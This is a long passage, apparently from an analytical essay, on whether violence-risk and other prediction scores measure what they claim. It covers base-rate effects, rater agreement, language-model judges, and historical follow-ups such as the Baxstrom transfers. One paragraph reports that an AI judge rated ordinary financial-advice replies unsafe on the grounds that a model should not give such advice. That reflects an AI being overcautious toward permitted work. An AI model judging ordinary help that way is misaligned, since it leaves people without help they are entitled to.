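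Coston uses this case to explain the method's limits. Even if COMPAS clearly passed the test, this would show only that it predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race, and re-arrest is a doubtful proxy for crime. The data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail and had no opportunity to reoffend, although courts use the scores for them too.

### How base rates can decide the result

The following objection is original analysis and doesn't come from Coston's paper. A score with no information about an outcome can still have a low loss if the outcome is rare. After calibration, such a score gives everyone the same probability, the base rate p, and its expected squared error is:

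p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

Suppose 0.1% of users commit violence and 30% write violent fiction. A score made of random numbers would have a loss of about 0.001 for violence and 0.21 for fiction. It would pass Coston's test because the loss for fiction is higher. A score that contained no information about violence would fail the comparison of average losses only if it reduced the loss for fiction by more than 99.5%. Log loss has the same problem, with values of about 0.008 for violence and 0.61 for fiction.

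Medical statisticians know this property of the average squared error, which they call the Brier score. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, found that the score can rank tests differently depending on how common a disease is. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns against comparing Brier scores across groups with different outcome rates, because even perfect models would get different scores.

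Coston's paper addresses base rates through separate calibration. This corrects raw scores, which may be far too high or too low for a rare outcome, but it doesn't make the losses comparable, because a useless score still has a loss of p(1 − p) after calibration. The paper also includes a negative control in which final grades serve as the impermissible outcome, and the model correctly doesn't pass the test. But about half the students count as positive on both measures of grades, so this check couldn't have revealed the base-rate problem.

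Another result in the paper does reveal the problem. When high family income was the impermissible outcome, the admissions model failed the test because its loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of applicants. Yet on the index, it predicted income barely better than chance (.54, compared with .65 for final grades). About 8% of applicants had high family incomes, so a useless score that gave every applicant an 8% chance of a high income would have a tiny loss for the other 92%.

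Race has the same problem, since the data code about 93% of the applicants as white. A useless score would have a loss of about 0.25 for first-year grades and 0.06 for race, a gap of 0.19, which is the same gap that Coston reports. The model would therefore have failed for race whatever it had learned, and so would the retrained one. There is still evidence against the original model, because the index doesn't depend on base rates and is far higher for race than for any acceptable outcome. For the retrained model, the index is .64 for race and between .60 and .65 for the other outcomes, so it is reasonable to doubt the repair, but the failed test gives no further reason to doubt it. The gender result is more reliable, because gender and grades both divide the students roughly in half.

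The age result for COMPAS also changes. In the widely used version of these data, about 45% of defendants were re-arrested within two years and about 21% were under 25, so a useless score would do better on age than on re-arrest by about 0.08. COMPAS did better on age by only 0.06, so it contains more information about re-arrest than about age. But the index is almost the same for both (.70 and .69), so it is unclear how much COMPAS measures besides youth. About half the defendants were Black, so base rates hardly affect the comparison with race.

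### Comparing each loss with a useless score's

Developers can correct for much of this by measuring how far a score improves on a useless one. *Risk prediction for individual patients* gives the usual formula:

scaled score = 1 − loss / (p(1 − p))

A useless score now gets about 0 for every outcome, so it no longer passes the test. Squaring COMPAS's correlations gives estimated scaled values of roughly 13% for re-arrest and 6% for age. For the admissions model, Coston's figures imply about 5% for first-year grades and very roughly 20% for race, so the race finding still holds after the correction.

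The scaled score tends to mislead in the opposite way when outcomes are rare. Suppose a score flags the 1% of users who have a 5% chance of violence, about 100 times the risk of everyone else. If the overall rate is 0.1%, its scaled score for violence is only 2.4%. Suppose the same score also splits users into two halves, one with a 40% chance of writing violent fiction and the other with a 20% chance. Its scaled score for fiction is then 4.8%. By this measure it predicts fiction twice as well as violence, though most people would be much more impressed by how well it finds violence. Hoessly also notes that when everyone's true risk is close to the average, even perfect predictions of risk score about as badly as useless ones.

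Developers can't settle the comparison with a single number, but they can make two simple checks. They can run Coston's test on shuffled scores, which contain no information, and distrust the test if those scores pass. They can also check whether the real score still predicts the acceptable outcome among people who are alike on the impermissible outcome.

Suppose the company follows 10,000 users. Of these, 3,000 write violent fiction, and court records show that 200 later threatened someone. For simplicity, each user's violence-risk score is either high or low. All the figures are invented.

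| | Threatened someone | Writes violent fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Rate among 3,100 high scorers | 2.7% | 77% |
| Rate among 6,900 low scorers | 1.7% | 9% |
| Loss of a useless score | 0.0196 | 0.210 |
| Loss of the company's score | 0.0196 | 0.109 |
| Improvement | 0.1% | 48% |

The company could truthfully report that high scorers are about 1.6 times as likely to threaten someone. Its score would also easily pass Coston's test, because for all 9,800 users who threatened nobody, the loss is lower for threats than for fiction. Shuffled scores would pass too, so the company should recognize that passing the test means nothing.

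Among the fiction writers, 72 of 2,400 high scorers and 18 of 600 low scorers threatened someone, which is 3% in both groups. Among the other users, 11 of 700 high scorers and 99 of 6,300 low scorers did, or 1.6% in both. Once the company knows whether a user writes violent fiction, the score doesn't help it predict threats. The score predicted threats only because fiction writers tended to score high and, in this sample, made somewhat more threats.

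### When every proxy has the same fault

Even with the base rates corrected, Coston's test can't detect a fault that all the acceptable proxies share. Suppose the company has no court records and uses three acceptable proxies instead: a reviewer's verdict of violence risk, a reviewer's decision to escalate the case, and a ban. The same reviewers produce all three, and they react to angry language. A model that detects only anger will predict all three better than it predicts youth or fiction, so it will pass the test.

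The company could use angry language as the impermissible outcome only if it already suspected that anger was the problem. Otherwise it needs an acceptable outcome from a different source, such as court records, or a negative control that the reviewers also judge, such as spam. Court records also have faults, but they are less likely to share the reviewers' faults.

### Proxy checks at Meta

Meta has built checks of this kind into its routine work. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares a convenient proxy with a "primary outcome" that is slow, rare or expensive to record. The software's 46 checks test whether the labelled cases resemble the whole population, whether the proxy matches the primary outcome for individuals, whether it gives the same averages, and whether the relationship holds across settings. One check compares the Brier score with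 the score from predicting the base rate for every case.

Teams at Meta accepted a proxy in four of six uses, one after an adjustment, and rejected every candidate in the other two. Meta altered the published figures somewhat for confidentiality.

One accepted proxy was a model that predicts whether customers will fail to pay, which otherwise takes more than 60 days to find out. The model was imprecise about individuals, but in 23 of 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, it correctly identified whether a change had raised or lowered the outcome. Meta now uses it to judge the direction of an effect but not the size. A chatbot company might similarly find that it can use a violence-risk score to tell whether a new safeguard reduces threats overall, even if the score is too inaccurate to justify banning anyone.

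The other detailed case concerns scams on a messaging platform. Experts had labelled about 42,000 accounts, but these came from a review queue full of already flagged accounts. One proxy agreed strongly with the experts on those accounts. When the team gave more weight to the kinds of account that the queue had mostly left out, it estimated that the three candidate proxies caught only 17% to 32% of scams, and its estimate of the share of scam accounts fell from 31.9% to 3.0%. The 3.0% is uncertain because the weighting relied heavily on a small part of the sample. A standard correction that treated the labelled accounts as representative would have given 10.7%. The fictitious company's 98% could fall just as sharply, because its test accounts also came from a filter.

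Darmon and colleagues note that their software compares one proxy with one primary outcome at a time and establishes only that the two agree. In the scam case, it would establish only that the proxy agrees with the experts' verdicts, which could be wrong.

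## Agreement between raters and between methods

The experts who labelled scam accounts for Meta and the fictitious company's reviewers could all have been wrong. A cheap way to look for such errors is to have a second reviewer judge the same cases without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts. If two competent reviewers reach different verdicts on the same transcript, either one of them is wrong or the question has no single right answer. The company can discover this before it trains a model, and without waiting to see who commits violence.

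The company can learn more by asking each reviewer to judge 100 of the accounts again a month later. Reviewers who contradict their own earlier verdicts are careless or guessing. If reviewers repeat their own verdicts but disagree with each other, they probably define "violence risk" differently. The company can then show them more of each account. If they begin to agree, the first transcripts left out facts they needed.

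Agreement is much weaker evidence, because raters can share a mistake, as people do when a face gives them all the same false impression. Guidelines can also produce agreement about almost anything. If they told reviewers to mark every account that mentions a knife, the reviewers would agree almost perfectly, but many of the accounts they marked would belong to cooks. A company that rewrites its guidelines to raise agreement may therefore make the verdicts more uniform without making them more accurate.

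### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is also misleading when a category is rare, since two reviewers who mark hardly anything will agree about most accounts by chance. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction called kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

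Suppose two of the company's reviewers judge the same 10,000 accounts, and each marks 200 as violence risks.

| | Second reviewer: risk | Second reviewer: no risk |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: risk | 40 | 160 |
| First reviewer: no risk | 160 | 9,640 |

They agree on 9,680 accounts, or 96.8%. If each had picked 200 accounts at random, they would have agreed on about 9,608, or 96.08%. Kappa is therefore:

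(0.968 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.18

When one reviewer marks an account, the other marks it only one time in five. The 96.8% agreement comes almost entirely from accounts that neither reviewer marked.

Kappa also depends on the base rate, so a low value doesn't always mean that the target is ill-defined. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of the risky accounts and wrongly mark 2% of the harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is about .63 in a batch where half the accounts are risky, but about .22 in a batch where 1% are, although their skill is the same. The company should therefore also measure agreement on a batch with roughly equal numbers of marked and unmarked accounts. But it shouldn't ignore the .22, since only about 29% of the accounts each reviewer marks in that batch are really risky.

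### Six language models rate intent

Companies also use language models as reviewers. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models to rate users' intent as definitely benign, unclear ("dual-use") or definitely malicious. They used 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, and 56 about violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. In one of the 300, the user gives a software engineer's salary, bank balance and credit history, and asks for a suitable credit limit.

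The table shows how the models rated the English requests. Nearly all the remaining ratings should be "malicious".

| Model | Advice: benign | Advice: unclear | Violence and crime: benign | Violence and crime: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 25% | 7% | 18% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 68% | 29% | 0% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 14% | 2% | 20% |
| Command A | 75% | 24% | 0% | 27% |
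| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 16% | 7% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13% | 59% | 0% | 6% |

Llama rated 81% of the advice requests benign and Gemma only 13%, so they disagreed about at least two thirds of the requests. Models with similar percentages may also disagree, since they may have rated different requests benign.

The models agreed more closely on violence and crime, where none rated more than about 7% of the requests benign. But the share rated malicious ranged from about 58% for Llama to 94% for Gemma. The models agreed more on whether something was wrong with these requests than on whether the user definitely meant harm.

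Part of the trouble is probably that the instructions combine two questions in one score. They tell the model to assess how much of a safety risk a request poses, and then to give a score that classifies the user's intent. A sensible judge could think it risky to let a chatbot set credit limits but believe the person asking is a well-meaning bank clerk.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't report kappa for intent, but they do report chance-corrected agreement on a related task, in which the same six models judged GPT-4o Mini's replies to the requests. They mainly use Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two raters. The models agreed 74% of the time on whether an English reply to an advice request was safe, but alpha was −0.04, no better than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these replies unsafe because, it said, a language model shouldn't give such advice.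 This looks like a different definition of safety rather than carelessness. For replies to the requests about violence and crime, alpha was 0.60 on safety and 0.90 on whether the reply was a refusal, which is evident from the text.

GPT-4o Mini's safety verdicts on the advice replies agreed perfectly across all six languages tested, apparently because it gave every reply the same verdict.

These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may agree more often. A majority vote among several models would reduce random mistakes, but it would also hide that the models apply different definitions.

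### What OpenAI's clinicians agreed about

Human experts also disagree about sensitive conversations. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies in serious mental health situations and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

The clinicians agreed on whether the chatbot's reply was desirable, which is a different question from whether the user was suicidal or psychotic. Two clinicians could agree that a user was in danger but disagree about whether to give a helpline number immediately. They could also approve of the same gentle reply while disagreeing about the danger.

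OpenAI calls the 71% to 77% agreement "fair" but gives no kappa, which can't be calculated from the percentages alone. Kappa would be .42 to .54 if the clinicians found half the replies desirable, but only about .09 to .28 if they found 80% desirable.

In the same announcement, OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change such figures, but it doesn't report how often clinicians agree about which users show those signs. A company that wants to classify users needs to know that rate of agreement, and can't substitute the rate of agreement about replies.

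### Training a classifier on written intents

Reviewers might agree more, and models might learn more, if someone had to write down what the user was trying to do. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, collected such statements for 1,275 difficult prompts, chosen because an earlier set of classifiers had given them a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. Six university students saw only the prompt, wrote one sentence about the user's intent, and rated the prompt's harmfulness on a four-point scale. For a prompt that asked for an insult for someone with a hairy back, the intent was "Get ways to insult someone" and the rating was "Completely Harmful".

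When the researchers reduced the ratings to safe or harmful, the students' kappa was .55. That is respectable for prompts chosen because they were hard, although the researchers had already removed 11% of the annotations, mostly ones the students had flagged as unusable or too ambiguous. The students reversed the original dataset's label for 27.5% of the prompts, so a model trained on the original labels would have learned many that these students rejected.

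The researchers then trained two versions of a small model, both of which had to state an intent before giving a verdict. They rewarded both for giving the right verdict in the right format, and rewarded one of them also for stating an intent that matched the student's. They tested both on five other collections of prompts using F1, a 0-to-1 score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught. The extra reward raised average F1 from .818 to .836.

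This is good evidence that the written intents helped, because both versions had to write an intent and only the reward differed. The largest gains were on real chatbot conversations (.685 to .743) and on a test for false alarms about innocent prompts (.904 to .958). F1 fell slightly on two of the other three collections. The model seems to have learned to rely less on alarming words and more on what the prompt asked for.

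It is much less clear that the model learned to detect what users intend. Nobody asked the people who wrote the prompts what they wanted. The students had instructions to infer intent from the prompt alone and not to guess at motives beyond the text. Their sentences therefore describe the apparent purpose of a request, and don't establish that the user planned to harm anyone or had any of the grades of intent defined in criminal law.

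Other results suggest that some of the gain came from better or better-explained labels. In a separate experiment, replacing the original labels with the students' labels raised average F1 from .800 to .811, and adding the written intents raised it to .822, so about half of that improvement came from the new labels alone. Ferrao and colleagues also found at least six prompts for which an earlier model and the best model stated nearly the same intent but gave opposite verdicts. The best model was right each time, so it must have improved at deciding what counts as harmful.

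The extra reward also depended on whether another model labeled two intents as matching. That model's labels agreed with a human expert's in 74% of cases, with a kappa of .48. Two people doing the same task agreed in 80% of cases, with a kappa of .60.

A test of real intent would need prompts from volunteers whose purposes the researchers knew. Some volunteers should send the same words for different purposes, as the novelist and the poisoner would, to show how much about their intent the text leaves out.

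### Personality scores and questionnaires

Agreement between reviewers of the same transcript is mainly evidence of reliability, so comparing different methods is more informative. Personality is a useful case because researchers can compare scores inferred from text or online behaviour with people's own questionnaire answers.

*Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) reviewed 220 papers on such inferences. Only about 20% clearly used separate data for training, adjusting and testing a model. Among the more careful studies, the highest credible correlations between inferred traits and questionnaire scores were between .42 and .48, depending on the trait. Two different questionnaires for the same Big Five trait usually correlate between .6 and .9.

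If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .45 means the model correctly picks the more extraverted of two people about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. That accuracy could be useful for comparing large groups but is a poor basis for a decision about one person.

The inferred traits were also less distinct from one another. In two studies that allowed the comparison, they correlated more strongly with each other than the questionnaire traits did. An inferred trait also often correlated more strongly with the other inferred traits than with the questionnaire trait of the same name. In another study, two underlying dimensions accounted for 72% of the variation in software developers' five predicted traits. The models' trait scores may reflect a few general impressions under different names.

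Novikov and colleagues also found that models match strangers' opinions of a person better than they match the person's own answers. In one study, models used the pictures people had marked as favourites on Flickr, a photo-sharing website. The models' scores correlated .22 to .28 with the people's questionnaires but .54 to .70 with strangers' ratings. Novikov and colleagues think this is probably because models and strangers usually work from the same information. A chatbot company's model will therefore probably agree with reviewers who read the same chats, even if both are wrong about the user.

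### Newer results with language models

Language models can score personality without special training, but the results vary widely. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on transcripts of interviews in which people talked about recent experiences. The models' scores had very little to do with how people described themselves on a questionnaire. The best correlation with any item was .27, and most kappas were below .10. Yet a model's trait scores agreed almost perfectly across three runs on the same transcripts, with reliabilities from .81 to 1.00.

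Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had better results when seven models scored spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores matched self-reports about as well as other people's ratings of a person usually do, or better. Averaging the models' scores worked best. *Stories of Your Life as Others*, a 2026 paper by Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, gives the correlation for the streams of thought as .415, which is close to the limit that Novikov and colleagues found for older methods.

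The same research group then tried to measure mental health problems in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026). Each day, usually for two weeks, 108 people spent about a minute describing the day's most significant event. Six models scored the transcripts on five kinds of problem. The scores' average correlation with self-reports was .42 when comparing different people and .28 when comparing different days for the same person. Each score correlated most strongly with the self-report of the same problem, so the five scores remained distinct, unlike many earlier predictions.

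The exceptions matter for a violence-risk score because one of the five was antagonism, which includes aggressive behaviour. The models' antagonism scores did not relate to other measures, such as interpersonal problems, the way self-reported antagonism did. The models may have misjudged antagonism, or antagonistic people may describe themselves inaccurately.

A very high correlation also needs an explanation. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80% of the earlier interviews. In its best run, the model's scores for the other 20% correlated with questionnaire scores at .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness. When people fill in a personality questionnaire twice within a few weeks, their two sets of scores typically correlate only slightly better, at .67 to .85. But the interviews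 came from five studies, of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, injured or traumatised people, students and other adults, and the questions differed between studies. If firefighters rated themselves as more conscientious than students did, a model could score well by recognising talk about fires. A developer can check for this by calculating the correlation within each group.

Wigler and colleagues obtained a correlation of .75 in a different way. One language model wrote personality descriptions of 290 people from their questionnaire results, and a second wrote a life story from each description. A third then estimated the questionnaire scores from the story alone. This shows that models can recover traits from text written to express them. Real people seldom write for that purpose, and the researchers say their figure isn't comparable with figures for human text. The company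 should be equally careful with its invented test conversations, because their writers set out to make a threat recognisable.

### Two groups label the same accounts

The fictitious company can apply this by having people with different training judge the same accounts. It selects 400 accounts, half of them flagged by its system, and asks two groups to mark the ones that pose a risk of violence. The first group is moderators who know the company's guidelines. The second is threat assessors who normally work with schools and courts and have never seen those guidelines. No rater sees the model's scores or anyone else's verdicts.

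In this invented result, each moderator marks 160 accounts and each assessor marks 80.

| Pair | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two moderators | 90% | .79 |
| Two threat assessors | 90% | .69 |
| One moderator and one assessor | 62% | .14 |

If the company had tested only its moderators, it would have concluded that its labels were excellent. The other rows show that each group is internally consistent, but the two groups mean different things by "violence risk". A moderator and an assessor have 44 marked accounts in common, compared with the 32 expected by chance.

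The company should next read the accounts on which the groups disagree. Perhaps the moderators marked graphic insults because the guidelines list violent language, while the assessors marked calm messages about a former girlfriend's daily movements. If so, the company has to decide which meaning it wants the labels to have before it collects more.

The company could then ask both groups to relabel the same accounts, this time only for stated threats. If kappa between the groups rises to .80, the narrower definition works for people with different training. If it stays near .14, the definition is still unclear or the groups are ignoring it. The company should keep the disputed accounts in its test data, because a model tested only on accounts that everyone finds easy will look more accurate than it is.

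High agreement between the two groups from the start would be more encouraging than agreement among moderators, because the assessors couldn't have learned to agree from the guidelines. But the groups could share a stereotype, and both would be reading the same words, so the company would also need a different method, such as interviews with consenting users.

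## Follow-up studies of people judged dangerous

Two groups of experts can agree about who is dangerous and both be wrong. A more direct check is to record their judgements, wait, and count how many of the people they judged dangerous become violent. Researchers have seldom been able to do this with the people who worry experts most, because the authorities usually detain them, which leaves them few chances to show that they are harmless. Some of the best evidence comes from cases in which a court forced the authorities to release such people.

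### The patients New York had to transfer

In 1961 New York moved Johnnie Baxstrom, who was serving a prison sentence for assault, to a hospital for mentally ill convicts. When his sentence ended that December, the state kept him there because its psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. The US Supreme Court ruled against the state in *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), partly because the state had denied him a jury trial on whether he was dangerous, which the law gave other patients. New York then transferred 967 patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to ordinary ones.

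This was close to an experiment because nobody could hold back the most worrying cases. Psychiatrists had in effect judged all of these patients too dangerous to move, and the state moved them anyway. Monahan recounts in *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior* that the receiving hospitals set up secure wards and taught their staff judo. *Operation Baxstrom After One Year* reports that after a year the hospitals had released more than 200 of the patients and certified only seven as too dangerous to keep.

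The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza studied what happened to the patients over four years. Steadman's *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* reports that only 26 of the 967 patients (2.7%) returned to a hospital for the criminally insane. In a sample of 246 patients, 20% had some record of assault, in hospital or outside. The hospitals released 121 of the sample, who spent an average of about two and a half years in the community. Police arrested 21 of them and courts convicted nine, mostly of minor offences.

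The psychiatrists' error rate depends on what they meant by "too dangerous for a civil hospital," which nobody had asked them to specify. They were wrong about 97% of the time if they meant that an ordinary hospital couldn't manage the patient, and about 80% of the time if they meant that the patient would assault someone within four years.

The psychiatrists' judgements may have had some predictive value. Steadman also studied 359 patients whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer in the two years before the ruling, and only 6% had a recorded assault. But these men were ten years older on average (58 against 48), which could explain much of the difference.

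The Baxstrom patients were also unusual. They were middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in hospitals for the criminally insane, so their later behaviour is weak evidence of how a newly arrested 25-year-old would behave. Steadman warned against using the results to argue for closing such hospitals. After four years, about half the patients were still in ordinary hospitals, where staff may have prevented some assaults.

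A similar ruling in Pennsylvania led to the release of 438 patients, and researchers found that 14% of them injured somebody over the next four years. Both studies indicate that psychiatrists greatly overestimated how many long-term patients would be violent.

### Predictions of violence in court

The court-ordered transfers lacked a proper comparison group of patients whom psychiatrists had judged safe. Monahan's review covers eight follow-up studies, four of which allow this comparison. In the most thorough study, by Harry Kozol and colleagues, at least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examined each of almost 600 offenders.

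| People followed, and what counted as a failure | Judged dangerous | Judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Kozol's offenders: serious assault within five years | 34.7% | 8% |
| Patients at Maryland's Patuxent Institution: any new offence within three years | 39–46% | 7% |
| Californian parolees: violent crime within one year | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| New York defendants unfit for trial: arrest for violence after release | 14% | 16% |

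In California and New York, the predictions were almost useless. Kozol's team did much better, although about two thirds of the people they judged dangerous were not found to have committed a serious assault. The Patuxent figures look best but are hard to interpret. The patients whom staff considered safe continued treatment as outpatients, while courts had released the others against the staff's advice, so treatment and supervision could explain part of the difference in reoffending. The researchers also counted any offence, violent or not.

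In *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (1981), Monahan concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in at most one out of three predictions of violence. The predictions covered several years and concerned mentally ill people in institutions who had been violent before. The figure was central to *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), a U.S. Supreme Court death penalty case.

A Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. To sentence him to death, it also had to find that he would probably commit further violent crimes. He had four earlier convictions, none for violence. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him answered a hypothetical question describing his record and the murder. One of them, James Grigson, told the jury there was a "one hundred percent and absolute" chance of future violence. The jury deliberated for an hour and sentenced Barefoot to death.

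The American Psychiatric Association supported Barefoot in a brief to the Supreme Court. It said that about two out of three psychiatric predictions of long-term violence were wrong, that psychiatrists had no special skill in making them, and that a layman with the relevant statistics could do at least as well.

The court upheld the sentence. It said that banning such testimony would be "somewhat like asking us to disinvent the wheel", because judges and parole boards predict behaviour all the time. It reasoned that if jurors could make these predictions, it made little sense to stop psychiatrists from offering an opinion. The court also observed that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong about dangerousness, "only most of the time", and that the defence could cross-examine them and call its own experts.

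Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that a capital case requires more reliable evidence and that jurors would find it hard to discount a doctor's opinion. His worry was reasonable, since cross-examination can expose a witness's uncertainty but can't supply the missing follow-up data. Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, described the ruling as the most heavily criticised criminal procedure decision in modern history. The ruling settled what a jury may hear, so it isn't evidence that the predictions were accurate.

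### What "wrong two times out of three" leaves out

Both sides in *Barefoot* treated the share of violence predictions that proved correct as the measure of their accuracy. *Assessing the Risk of Violence* (Mossman, 2000) uses the example of an airport metal detector to show why this is a mistake. The detector sounds for 99.9% of armed passengers and 10% of unarmed ones. If one passenger in 1,000 is armed, 99% of its alarms will be false. It is still a good detector, and most of its alarms are false only because few passengers carry weapons.

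The same applies to Kozol's study. Only 11% of the offenders committed a serious assault, so a team that picked people at random would have been right 11% of the time. Of the people Kozol's team judged dangerous, 35% committed a serious assault.

Mossman used the same index as for the polygraph, where .5 is chance, to recalculate the results of four long-term studies. Kozol's team scored .76 and the New York psychiatrists .48. Patuxent's own results gave .82, but a later study of its inmates by Steadman gave .58. The average was .67, about the same as for predictions covering the next few days (.69) or months (.72). On average, clinicians' predictions were better than chance, but in some places they were not.

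### Simple rules against expert judgement

Defenders of statistical tools argue that officials will make predictions anyway, so the choice is between a tool and unaided judgement. Mossman notes that simple formulas usually outperform clinical judgement in many kinds of task, including predicting violence. They also apply the same rule to everyone, and outsiders can inspect it.

One reason for their success is that irrelevant facts easily distract people. *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* describes a 1966 experiment in which psychologists predicted students' grades from four facts, such as rank in high school, or from the same four plus 18 others. They were less accurate but more confident with the longer list.

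Cocozza and Steadman created an early statistical rule by combining each Baxstrom patient's age with a score from 0 to 15 for the seriousness of his criminal record. Among 98 patients released into the community, 36 were under 50 and scored at least 5. Eleven of these 36 (31%) later behaved violently, compared with three of the other 62 (5%).

Two facts had separated the violent patients from the others quite well. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to detain would have held 25 people who harmed nobody in order to stop 11 who did. Counting the three violent patients it released, it would have made 28 mistakes, compared with 14 if it had predicted that nobody would be violent. The researchers had also chosen the cut-offs after seeing the results, so the rule would probably have done worse on new patients.

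Later tools were more elaborate. In 2012 Seena Fazel and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled results from 73 samples and nearly 25,000 people. For tools used to predict violence, a median of 41% of the people classed as higher-risk went on to offend violently, and a median of 91% of those classed as low-risk did not. These tools were more useful for identifying people who were unlikely to be violent than people who would be.

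Even a tool that predicts violence unusually well may not change what doctors do. Mossman imagines one that scores .83, well above average for its time, in a group of 320 patients of whom a quarter will be violent. Half of the 120 patients it labels high-risk become violent, as do 10% of the 200 it labels low-risk. Few doctors would ignore a 10% chance of serious violence, so most would take precautions with both groups.

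A rule can predict violence better than a psychiatrist without measuring dangerousness. Under Cocozza and Steadman's rule, a patient left the higher-risk group when he turned fifty, even if his intentions had not changed.

### Machine learning for suicide and self-harm

Machine learning lets developers use far more facts than age and criminal record. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. Depending on the outcome and study design, the algorithms identified 45% to 82% of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. They correctly classed 91% to 95% of the others as low-risk. In the populations studied, only 6% to 17% of the people classed as high-risk later harmed themselves or died by suicide. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms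 do no better than older questionnaires.

Some of the original studies reported much better figures because of how they chose their samples. Cansel's 2023 study in Turkey compared people who had attempted suicide with healthy controls. Of its 218 subjects, 45% had attempted suicide, and 84% of the algorithm's alarms were correct. In a hospital population where 1% of patients will harm themselves, an algorithm with the same catch rate and false alarm rate would be correct in about 6% of its alarms.

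Spittal and colleagues apply one hypothetical algorithm to several populations to show how much the setting matters. A flag from the algorithm raises a person's estimated odds of the outcome tenfold, slightly better than the best pooled result.

| Population and outcome over one year | Share who have the outcome | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| General population: suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
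| Patients discharged after self-harm: suicide | 2% | 17% |
| Patients discharged after self-harm: further self-harm | 16% | 66% |

*Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* gives an index of .84 for suicide attempts. The index doesn't depend on how common attempts are, so a hospital can't use it to tell how many flags would be correct.

Spittal and colleagues consider the algorithms too inaccurate for screening people or deciding who gets treatment. They recommend assessing the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm and offering them all effective aftercare. The stronger reasons for this advice are that the algorithms miss many of the people who later die, and that hospitals can offer good aftercare without ranking patients first. The 17% in the table isn't enough reason by itself, since any doctor would take a 17% chance of suicide seriously.

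### A hundred violent users among 10 million

A chatbot company would be screening the general public, so it faces a problem like the one in the table's first row. Suppose a company has 10 million account holders, 100 of whom will commit serious violence in the next year. Its classifier correctly flags 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is far better than any tool described above.

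| | Will commit serious violence | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,910 |

The positive predictive value is:

90 / 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the flagged people are harmless. If the company sent every name to the police and officers visited ten people a day, the visits would take almost three years. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in 111,000.

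These figures limit what the company can reasonably do. Most airline passengers don't mind emptying their pockets when a metal detector sounds, but a police visit or the loss of an account is much worse for a harmless user. Even if the company used the flags only to choose which accounts to read, its reviewers would see about 111 harmless users for each dangerous one and could easily stop paying attention. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, mention the same danger with a hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system raised alerts for 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis.

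But a positive predictive value of 0.9% doesn't show that the score fails to measure violence risk. The flagged users are about 900 times as likely to commit serious violence as the average user. Even a sound measure would produce mostly false alarms if it were occasionally wrong about something this rare.

The table would not show that the score is valid either. A classifier might produce the same numbers by recognising accounts whose records the police had already requested, without using anything the users wrote. A high predictive value can also mislead. If 60% of a group of prisoners will reoffend, a coin toss will be correct for about 60% of the prisoners it flags.

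The company wouldn't know the 90% precisely either. If it knew of only ten users who had become violent, and the classifier had flagged nine of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anything from about 55% to nearly 100%.

### When the recorded outcome is a poor proxy

All these calculations assume that researchers can tell who became violent, which they usually judge by arrests. Police arrested 20 of the 98 released Baxstrom patients, but Cocozza and Steadman found that only seven of the arrests were for violence. Seven other patients had been violent but went back to hospital without an arrest. As a proxy label for violence, arrest was therefore wrong about 13 of the 20 arrested patients and missed half of the violent ones.

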